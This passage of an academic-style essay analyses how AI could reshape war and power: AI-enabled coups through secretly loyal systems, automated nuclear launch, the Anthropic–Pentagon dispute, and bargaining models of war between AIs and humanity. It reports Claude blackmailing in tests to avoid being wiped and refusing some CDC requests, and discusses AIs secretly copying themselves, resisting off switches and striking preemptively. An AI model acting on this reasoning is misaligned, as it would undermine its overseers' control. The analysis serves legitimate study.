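Changes inside a state can do more than weaken a restraint. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but the units they needed would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. With advanced AI, the hardliners could have used machines instead of those units.

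Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a secret loyalty that testing misses and that remains when the army deploys it. Or a few people in a company or government could keep exclusive control of a system far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. As safeguards, the researchers propose systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable models. All this assumes that AI can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and that a government has let it.

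The argument still has to explain how AI's effects inside a state could lead to war between states. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how different dictatorships behave abroad. Civilian regimes in which powerful colleagues could punish the leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while dictators without such colleagues were more inclined to start conflicts. If AI allows a ruler to govern without powerful colleagues, it moves the state towards the more dangerous type, even if nobody stages a coup.

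AI could also weaken one motive for war. An old second-image theory holds that rulers start foreign wars to unite a restless population, and a ruler whose machines keep perfect order at home has less need to do so. Weeks's finding is better evidence than this speculation, but the dictators she studied still depended on human soldiers, who could desert.

AI might also weaken a state from below. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon worries that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction and to undermine social cohesion. He argues that this is a greater danger than war between great powers. Davidson and Fearon expect power to move in opposite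 directions, but both expect the first effects to occur inside the state.

### Threats that carry themselves out

A government can also change its command system to change what its rivals believe. Nuclear threats against a country that can strike back are hard to make credible, because carrying them out would be close to suicide. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window should win, because his opponent then knows he can't swerve.

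Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who observed that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with a system called Dead Hand. Once someone had activated it, its sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

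Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a threat more effective. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons and said whether Britain should join the attack despite the threat.

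The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more willing to back down, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. Support for crossing it remained substantial, at 42 to 47 per cent.

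The wording of that experiment may have contributed to its result, because it stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment without that phrase, with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The MPs were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, yet they thought nuclear use equally likely either way, at about 39 per cent. This is odd, because according to the steering-wheel theory, automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two other explanations, and either may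 be right. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved and so been more cautious, or they may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to voters for retreating.

The evidence that automation helps a country get its way is moderately good, but the evidence about why is mixed. The experiments also removed a large practical difficulty by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Unlike a steering wheel thrown from a car, the absence of an off switch in software is hard to see from outside the Kremlin, and a rival who suspects there is one has less reason to yield.

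Even a threat that works better may be a terrible bargain. Let *y* be the chance that the other side backs down and *w* the chance of a launch if it doesn't. The risk of nuclear war is then

(1 − *y*) × *w*.

Suppose that when a leader keeps control, the other side gives in half the time, and he launches in one case in ten if it doesn't. The risk of a launch is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Now suppose that an automated system raises the chance of the other side giving in to 60 per cent, but launches nine times in ten if it doesn't. The risk becomes 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. The other side would have to give in about 94 per cent of the time to bring the risk back to 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the improvement that the MPs' answers suggest would be far too small to do that.

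The sum also leaves out false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of an American missile attack, judged it a computer error and didn't report it. With an automatic launcher, nobody would be there to make that judgment. The public in the first experiment thought a mistaken launch was over 13 points more likely with automation, while the MPs' answers showed no significant difference.

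Some governments have promised not to go down this road. In November 2024, as Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. Britain and France have also made public commitments of some kind, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, but Russia has not. (Fast automated forces can also tempt a rival to strike first, but that pressure arises between states and not within one.)

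### Anthropic and the Pentagon

States train their own soldiers, but they buy much of their AI from companies that have already shaped how it behaves. This can lead to disputes, such as the one between Anthropic and the American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law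 did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and indispensable. Anthropic refused, and in early March the department applied the label under two laws, which led to lawsuits in two courts.

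Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a proper chance to respond. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the department was running it. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its lack of trust in the company.

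On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the department's decision reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The second ruling did not overturn the first because they concern different laws, but the courts gave opposite accounts of why the government acted.

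Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

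The case shows that a supplier can affect what a state does through its contract and, more strongly, through training. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so the contract's restrictions worked only if the government kept its word. Training has a stronger effect because the buyer receives a system whose tendencies are already in place. The California case includes a small example from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Although nobody had meant to obstruct the agency, Claude refused some of its requests until the company and its partners fixed the problem.

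That incident gives the Pentagon's worry some basis, but it falls well short of showing that Claude would shut down in a battle. The government's better argument was about future restrictions. Its lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). New versions of a model arrive every few months, and each could come with different limits. Thayer (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it relies on reserves control over lawful uses.

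Anthropic's refusal resembled the sailors' refusal in 1918 in that both withheld help the government wanted. But unlike the sailors, who could stop the fleet, Anthropic could only lose a customer. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. If he was right, a company's scruples restrain a state only until the state changes suppliers, and a lasting limit would have to come from Congress. The government's ability to expel the company also suggests that Anthropic was acting here as part of the state's supply system rather than as a separate power. Still, the expulsion caused some difficulty: the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department required Anthropic to go on providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using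 it.

### What reform at home leaves in place

Suppose a democracy kept people in its army, required its president to ask the legislature before sending machines to war, left nuclear decisions to humans and wrote sensible limits on military AI into law. Waltz would answer that its neighbours would still have nobody to protect them if it changed its mind. In his 2001 preface, he remarked that Americans find it hard to believe that their country's power worries the states in its shadow even when its intentions are good. A legal limit on military AI may reflect good intentions, but the next legislature can repeal it. The democracy would also have reason to worry, because a rival that doesn't wait for a legislature may be able to move first.

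Waltz also doubted that the democratic peace could support strong conclusions. He called it "a thesis, or a purported fact, but not a theory", meaning that it describes a pattern without explaining it. Without knowing whether fear of casualties, slow legislatures or habits of compromise has kept democracies from fighting one another, we cannot predict how much peace would be lost if AI removed any one of them.

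Anarchy is common to all states, so it cannot explain which ones fight, but their internal make-up might. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Kargil War of 1999, between India and Pakistan, as the only direct conflict between nuclear powers large enough to meet the usual definition of a war. Both countries had elected prime ministers, so the war looks like an exception to the claim that democracies don't fight each other. Yet a handful of Pakistani generals had planned the operation, and people still dispute how much their prime minister knew. Anarchy allowed the war, but it could start only because a few officers were able to commit their country to it. AI that let a few people act without the cooperation of others would make more states like that.

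The second image therefore predicts that states which automate their forces or concentrate command will fight more often than similar states facing similar rivals. Testing this will be difficult because governments that expect a war have the strongest reason to automate, so a simple comparison would attribute to automation some wars that would have happened anyway. Better evidence would come from a state that gained or lost an AI system for reasons unrelated to its enemies. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was such a change, but it is a poor test because the United States was already in an active military conflict when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, and the department could replace Claude with another company's model.

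## The case for treating AI as a unit like a state or a firm

When the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, the company went to court. A state in the same dispute could not have gone to court, but it would have had an army, a treasury and perhaps some allies. Waltz's units are actors like that state. If an AI held resources that no government could take away, governments would have to deal with it roughly as they deal with one another, and a war between the AI and a government would be more a failure of diplomacy than a malfunction.

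### What makes something a unit

Waltz borrowed the idea from economics. In *Theory of International Politics* he compared states to firms in a market. A market forms without a designer as each firm pursues its own profits, and it creates competitive pressures that no firm intended and few can escape. In the same way, each state looks after itself, and together they create a system that limits what any of them can do.

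Waltz acknowledged one large difference between firms and states. Firms compete within limits that a government sets and enforces, so the police would step in if one firm burned down a rival's factory. States have no government above them, so each has to rely on the means it can generate and the arrangements it can make for itself. Waltz called this condition self-help.

Waltz also assumed that every state wants at least to survive. He was simplifying deliberately. States want many other things, and a few have chosen to merge with their neighbours, but a state that disappears can't pursue any other aim. Under these assumptions, units differ mainly in their capabilities, in which he included population, territory, natural resources, economic and military strength, and political stability and competence.

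Waltz knew that companies, churches and guerrilla movements also act across borders. He left them out of his theory because he defined the international system by its major actors, as economists define a market by its major firms. If four companies sell nearly all the cars, the market is an oligopoly, however many small workshops are also in business. He also thought that states make the rules for everyone else and can rewrite them when it matters. He expected states to last longer too, and said he would bet on them, perhaps even Uganda, over Ford, IBM and Shell to still be around in a hundred years.

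None of this excludes an AI in principle. Waltz wrote that theorists would have to stop treating states as central only if other actors came to rival the great powers, and he saw no sign of that in 1979. The East India Company shows how demanding that standard is. In the first half of the nineteenth century it governed much of India, collected taxes there and kept an army of more than 200,000 men, larger than those of most European kings. But its directors sat in London, under British law, and when Parliament passed a law after the rebellion of 1857 transferring its territories and forces to the Crown, the company gave them up.

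### How an AI compares

No AI system today practises self-help. Companies own the computers that AI systems run on, and if thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run), the company would call the police. An AI that secretly copied itself onto rented computers and paid for them from its own earnings would be closer to self-help, but the computers' owner could still remove it.

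A survival motive is easier to find. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) adopts the usual argument that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. An AI with no fear of death might therefore still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail when it was about to be wiped, but retraining made this rare.

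That result makes AI less like a state. Waltz could assume that states want to survive partly because those that neglect their survival tend to disappear, as unprofitable firms do. AI systems currently face the opposite pressure, because developers try to get rid of models that resist shutdown.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because even a secret police cannot threaten something that has no body to imprison and only simulates experience and emotion. That would make AI a very strange unit, since deterrence works only on those with something to lose. But even a system without feelings has something to lose if it pursues a goal, because it can fail to reach it. A chess program, for example, will give up a knight to save its queen. A threat to cut off computing power that an AI needs for its plans could likewise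 change those plans.

An AI mostly depends on others for its capabilities. It has no territory of its own and runs on hardware that someone else owns, in some state's territory. Its lack of territory can also be an advantage, because no single government could easily remove an AI with copies running in several countries.

The hardware also needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Only a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips, and they employ thousands of skilled people. An actor can depend on others in this way and still count as a unit. Before 1941 Japan was a great power even though it bought most of its oil from the United States. When the Americans stopped selling, Japan sent soldiers to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. An AI that lost its electricity couldn't seize a new supply unless it had robots or human allies.

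By Waltz's criteria, then, no existing AI is a unit. The case for this placement concerns what AI could become.

### War without an AI state

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers future AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do and plan accordingly, and are about as powerful as humanity. One difficulty is that such systems would have no government and so might never coordinate well enough to threaten anybody.

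He replies that they could build one gradually. AI workers might begin by going on strike. They could then pool money through digital banking or cryptocurrency, pay for research that benefits all AI systems, and set common policies by online poll. AIs that refused to cooperate would face cyberattacks. In time they might fund a police force to protect AI systems from hostile humans and rogue AIs, and tax those it protected. If the force grew until it could resist a small state, the AIs would have most of what a government has. Very large AI corporations that looked after the interests of AI systems could also reach that point.

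Each step is conceivable, but the sequence would require the owners of the hardware not to intervene. A company whose AI workers went on strike could restore last month's version of the model. Later steps are harder to reverse, so much depends on how long people fail to notice what is happening or find the arrangement too profitable to stop.

Goldstein also argues that AIs could fight without a state. Most wars today are civil wars, and they cause most war casualties. AIs and humans might share a country as two ethnic groups do, with the AIs forced to work and so having good reason to rebel. Even poorly coordinated AIs could wage a guerrilla campaign. In a country with weak institutions, they might win and establish an AI state that could fight ordinary wars against other states.

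He therefore counts as war any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of a goal. He intends his analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union, corporation or government of different AIs. He thinks the form of the agents matters less than the structure of the game they play.

This is why Goldstein places his analysis at the structural level and not among theories about individual leaders or interest groups. He looks for causes of war in the parties' relative power and incentives. His analysis can still be cited in support of treating AI as a unit, because Waltz's structure is an arrangement of units, and anyone who explains a war by relative power has to say whose power it is. Goldstein's parties are AI and humanity, so AI is one of the units, and the cause of the war lies in the relationship between the two.

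The civil-war version fits Waltz's framework less well, because a civil war takes place inside a state, where someone is supposed to be in charge. But once rebels can hold out against the government, no authority above both sides can enforce a deal between them, and in that respect they are in anarchy.

### Why rational enemies should settle

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle. He thought Waltz's answer was incomplete. Under anarchy nothing stops a state from using force, but that doesn't explain why two states would fight when they could agree beforehand on something like the war's likely result and avoid the destruction. If rational states could always find such a bargain, wars would have to come from defects in people or in particular states, and Waltz's third image would explain nothing.

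Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each person, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version that is easier to apply to other cases. A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of it. A's expected return from war is

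*p*(1 − *d*),

and A will accept any settlement that gives it more than this. B's expected return is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Since B keeps whatever A doesn't get, the most B will concede is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, A accepts anything above 0.4 and B concedes anything up to 0.6. The settlements between those limits form the bargaining range. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what B expects to get from war. With these numbers it would put both limits at 0.4 and leave nothing to bargain over. His argument survives the slip.)

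The width of the range, its upper limit minus its lower, is always *d*, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal. The width stays the same however lopsided the contest is. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92. B does badly, but both still prefer a settlement in that range to a war.

The model assumes that the parties can divide what they are disputing and that neither seeks risk. Fearon thought both assumptions reasonable for most disputes, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. He concluded that rational states fight for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer some deal to war but one side can't trust the other to keep it. Goldstein argues that both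 problems would be unusually severe between humans and AIs.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose that A is an AI and B is humanity, and that a war would again destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while the humans put the AI's chance at only 0.4. The AI then demands at least

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56,

and the humans will concede at most

1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52.

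No deal satisfies both. In general, bargaining fails when the two estimates differ by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which here is 25 percentage points.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect a wide gap. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. AIs and humans have never fought, so there is no record of past wars between them. Much of the fighting might be over data and networks instead of land, and nerve gas and germs would not harm a computer. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and even their makers have little insight into how they will pursue a goal.

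All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but both sides might be equally uncertain. Goldstein therefore adds that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people will refuse to believe an AI could be anything but a docile servant. Such people would put the AI's chance at zero. On the numbers above, they would concede at most 0.2, which the AI would accept only if it put its own chance at 25 per cent or less.

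These additions are not strictly rationalist by Fearon's standards. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they analyse the same evidence differently, at least one is reasoning imperfectly. If people underrate AIs out of contempt, that error belongs to Waltz's first image. Goldstein presents his theory as one in which war can come even when both sides play their best strategy, but his argument about disagreement is more plausible and less structural than that.

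A properly structural version of the argument would rely on secrets. Fearon recounts that on the eve of war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Japanese knew more because they had better intelligence and had recently reformed their army. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be strong, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

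An AI could be in Japan's position. If its strength lay in undiscovered flaws in human computer networks, it could prove that strength only by revealing the flaws, which engineers would then repair.

### Bargains that the future would undo

Even if the two sides agree about their strength today, they may expect it to change. Suppose they divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. Whoever wins a war in the first round keeps the pot in both, less the fifth that the war destroys. Humanity would have a 0.9 chance of winning now but only a 0.1 chance in the second round, because the AI is improving. If humanity fights now, it can expect

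0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44.

If humanity keeps the peace, the AI can give it at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first round. In the second round, the AI is strong enough to offer humanity no more than it would get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humanity, so it attacks.

In a better deal, the AI would give up the whole first pot and promise humanity half of the second. Humanity would receive 1.5 and the AI 0.5, while war now would leave the AI with an expected 0.16. Both would gain, but the AI would have a strong incentive to break its promise in the second round, and nobody could enforce it.

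The figure of 0.08 is based on the assumption that the stronger side dictates terms, as in Fearon's model of preventive war, but the result here doesn't depend on it. Even if humanity got the best settlement in the second round's bargaining range, 0.28, peace would be worth only 1.28. The size of the shift matters much more. If humanity's chance fell from 0.9 to 0.6 instead of 0.1, peace could be worth up to 1.48, and humanity would have no reason to attack.

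Powell found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, wars to gain the advantage of striking first, and wars over assets that confer future power. In each, a large and rapid shift in power causes bargaining to fail. Fearon adds that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not necessarily because it fears a later attack.

Goldstein expects large and rapid shifts from AI. Developers can make models more capable in a fairly predictable way by adding data and computing power, and they have money to gain by doing so. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also improve other AI systems, so that progress speeds up. No state has ever gained on its rivals in that manner. The AI, for its part, could see the danger of a preventive attack and strike before humanity did. (Two states racing to build AI could face the same problem with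 each other.)

Some of the disputes would be about future power. If humans and an AI bargained over whether it may improve itself, any human concession would strengthen the AI in the next round of bargaining. An off switch raises the same difficulty, because accepting one would weaken the AI. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage.

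His claim that no obvious compromise on self-improvement is possible may be too strong. Fearon found that disputes of this kind lead to war only if even the smallest feasible concession would produce a sudden large change in military odds. Computing power can be divided into small amounts, so an AI and its overseers might trade it a little at a time and watch what happens. An off switch is harder to divide, since one that works half the time is not much use.

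The AI's inability to make a binding promise might also have a technical solution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests giving AI agents a way to bind themselves to cooperate. It recalls the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because Russia could not credibly promise not to use its growing power. But agents that can bind themselves to cooperate may also bind themselves to threats, and if several rush to commit first, their commitments may clash. People would also need to verify that the promise was binding, which is difficult while so little is known about how these systems reach decisions.

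### No agreed place to stop

Once a war begins, the parties may still limit it. Goldstein describes the choice with a two-player version of Rousseau's stag hunt. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4. If both fight without restraint, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching the other's choice. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

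Human enemies often settle on limits to a war without discussing them. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are options that stand out to both sides, so each expects the other to choose them. A coastline can serve as a limit because an army either crosses the water or doesn't. "No nuclear weapons" works better than "only a few nuclear weapons" for the same reason. These limits usually need some symmetry. For example, each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

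Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AIs would lack this symmetry. If any AI system can be put to military use, there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the sparing of human civilians. AIs may have no farms or homes that a retreating army could leave standing. Their data centres may be inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people too. Distance weakens an army far from home, but it may do little to weaken an opponent that runs on a network.

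Fearon doubted that such problems cause many wars. Two sides that both want restraint and differ only in their expectations should be able to talk. A human government and an AI that speaks every human language could presumably discuss limits. But checking whether the other side is respecting a limit is harder than agreeing on one, particularly if the fighting takes place inside computers.

Missing focal points make a war worse once it starts, but if both sides know this in advance, they also have more reason to avoid it. Goldstein's argument leaves out this effect. In his game, limited war leaves the two sides with 0.8 between them and total war leaves 0.2, so for evenly matched sides the bargaining range before the war widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Nuclear weapons may have helped to keep the peace between the superpowers in much the same way.

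### What would make peace likelier

Goldstein's remedies address the causes of conflict he identifies. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he wants better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work, war games, and AIs that analyse information as people do. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving AI systems. To supply focal points, he would separate civilian AIs from military ones and revive the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that the superpowers publish "price lists" for the destruction of cities. In Goldstein's version, each human city might correspond to a particular cluster of computers. He also suggests that humans might give AIs a territory, and mentions Antarctica.

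These proposals can work against one another. Better tests would help if the danger came from disagreement, but a preventive war can start without any. If the tests showed clearly that AI would overtake humanity in three years, they would give people a reason to attack before then. Granting AIs territory would give the two sides a border to fight over instead of fighting everywhere, but it would also transfer power to AIs by giving them the item on Waltz's list that they most obviously lack.

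Some of his other proposals would keep AI from becoming a unit at all. Governments could give AIs legal rights and a strong national identity, so that each AI felt attached to an existing country rather than to AIs in general. Developers could build AIs with very different designs, which would make it harder for them to act together. Schelling observed that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate.

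Goldstein would also let AIs own property and make contracts, because trade makes peace more valuable, and would bring them into democratic politics, as citizens of existing states or of a democratic state of their own. The hope for an AI democracy rests on the democratic peace, the pattern that democracies rarely fight each other, which has been observed only among human states. If Kant was right that voters are reluctant to go to war because they would suffer its hardships themselves, AI voters that could restore themselves from backup copies might be less reluctant.

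### One superintelligence or several

So far the argument has treated AI as one party. But if artificial superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) come to shape the future, one might dominate or several might compete. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask which is more likely, and call this the polarity problem.

Their basic model has the first such AI planning to disable every potential rival, while the second prepares a defence. Three lengths of time decide the outcome: how long an attack takes, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AI lags behind the first. A single AI ends up in control if

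attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days to build and a defence about 3. The first AI then wins almost every time. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, while a defence still takes 3, its chance of winning is only about 0.3 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The inequality shows how much the first AI gains from its lead, since a rival may still lose even if it can build a defence faster than the first AI can build an attack.

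The two philosophers then let the AIs weigh risks. An AI that isn't sure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because an unseen leader may already be preparing to attack. Extra rivals also strengthen the case for defence, because an attacker that wants sole control has to beat all of them. An AI with an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of nine rivals has only a 39 per cent chance of beating all nine.

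In this model the AIs can attack or defend but not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend leaving bargaining out with Fearon's own argument that a weaker AI gains nothing by making concessions if the leader will still benefit from attacking afterwards. They allow that large gains from trade might change this. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several AIs are more likely than one for other reasons, including diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and the small gaps between competitors. Small gaps mean a short lag, which also favours several survivors in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

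They also think several superintelligences would be safer than one. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a world with one superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of going well. In a world with many, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might hold some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. This reasoning depends on the AIs' values varying independently. If the AIs were copies of one model, or were trained in similar ways, they might all share human values or all lack them, and many would be no safer than one.

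Scholars of great-power politics have been less optimistic about having many powers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that Waltz thought a world of two great powers stable, and that John Mearsheimer thought a world of several prone to conflict. The disagreement with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein is partly about what to fear. Waltz wanted to avoid war among the powers, while the two philosophers mainly want to prevent one power from completely controlling everybody else. They concede that frequent wars among superintelligences could kill humans as bystanders.

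They don't apply their model to a war between AIs and humans, because humans have no equivalent of the lag between one AI's rise and the next. They also expect disempowering humanity to look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack.

### Who would be on which side

A war between AI and humanity requires each to act more or less as a bloc. Goldstein replies that one agent, a swarm and a coalition all face the same game, but this holds only if the coalition stays together. AIs built by rival governments might have little in common apart from being AIs, and even identical copies could pursue different goals if their users gave them different instructions. Whether a thousand copies count as one actor also depends on the definition of an actor. The philosopher Christian List has proposed conditions involving beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them.

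States are not perfectly united either. Fearon treats each as a single rational actor for the sake of the argument, as economists treat firms, though he says domestic politics matters a great deal in practice. To count as a unit, an AI coalition would only need to be about as united as a functioning state.

Humanity falls much further short of being a unit. It has no government, and its most powerful states spend heavily preparing to fight one another. In the example of the shifting balance, "humanity" attacks because its chance of winning is about to collapse. But the United States and China would each have to decide whether to attack, and either might prefer to let its own AI grow stronger if the other's was growing too. Waltz expected states to ally with whoever could help them against the most threatening power. If AIs became units, his theory would more readily predict mixed alliances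 of states and AIs than a war between humans and AIs.

### Weak hosts and strong guests

Dependence on people also gives an AI a reason to settle. A war that wrecked power stations and chip factories would destroy much of what the AI wanted to win. If war destroyed half of everything in dispute instead of a fifth, the bargaining range for evenly matched sides would widen to between 0.25 and 0.75. Human control of electricity and chips would also lower the AI's chance of winning, which would reduce the smallest share it would accept in a settlement.

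But this restraint would weaken if robots learned to run the power stations. People would see that they were losing their best means of pressure and, like any declining power, would have an incentive to act early. The period in which an AI is becoming independent might be more dangerous than the periods before and after it.

An AI could become too strong for bargaining to matter. Goldstein excludes this case, remarking that strategic models do not apply to humans who step on anthills. Under the formula, humanity's share shrinks as an AI approaches that point. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.99 and a war would destroy only 1 per cent of what is at stake, the AI will accept no less than about 98 per cent. A bargaining range still exists, but the best deal in it for humanity is about 2 per cent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to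 the same worry and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

AI would resemble a unit in Waltz's sense only within a range of capability, where it is too powerful for governments to switch off but not so powerful that it can ignore them. Goldstein thinks this range is wide. But his own argument about sudden shifts in power suggests that an AI might not stay in it for long, so a treaty that took two years to negotiate could be out of date by the time the parties signed it.

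## The case for treating AI as a feature of the international system

AI could change how governments treat one another long before it is powerful enough to bargain with them, and even if it never disobeys anyone. On one account of the 1914 crisis, the railways made it harder for every government to back down, though they had no aims. On the structural view, AI works in the same way, by changing what each government has to fear from the others.

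Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether any new technology makes defensive preparations harder to tell from offensive ones, whether it adds to uncertainty, and whether it makes a competition look winner-take-all. For AI, the answer to all three questions may be yes.

### Finding hidden missiles

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find nearly all of a nuclear power's submarines and truck-mounted missiles at roughly the same time. Finding them means sifting through vast amounts of sonar recordings, satellite images and radio signals, which is the kind of work AI does well.

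If a country has ten hidden launchers and an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the enemy's chance of locating all ten is about one in a thousand. If its chance of locating each launcher is 90 per cent, its chance of locating all ten rises to 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it rises to 90 per cent. Most of the danger therefore comes with the last improvements in tracking. The chances may not be independent, however. If the launchers are submarines of one class, for example, a sound they all make could give them all away.

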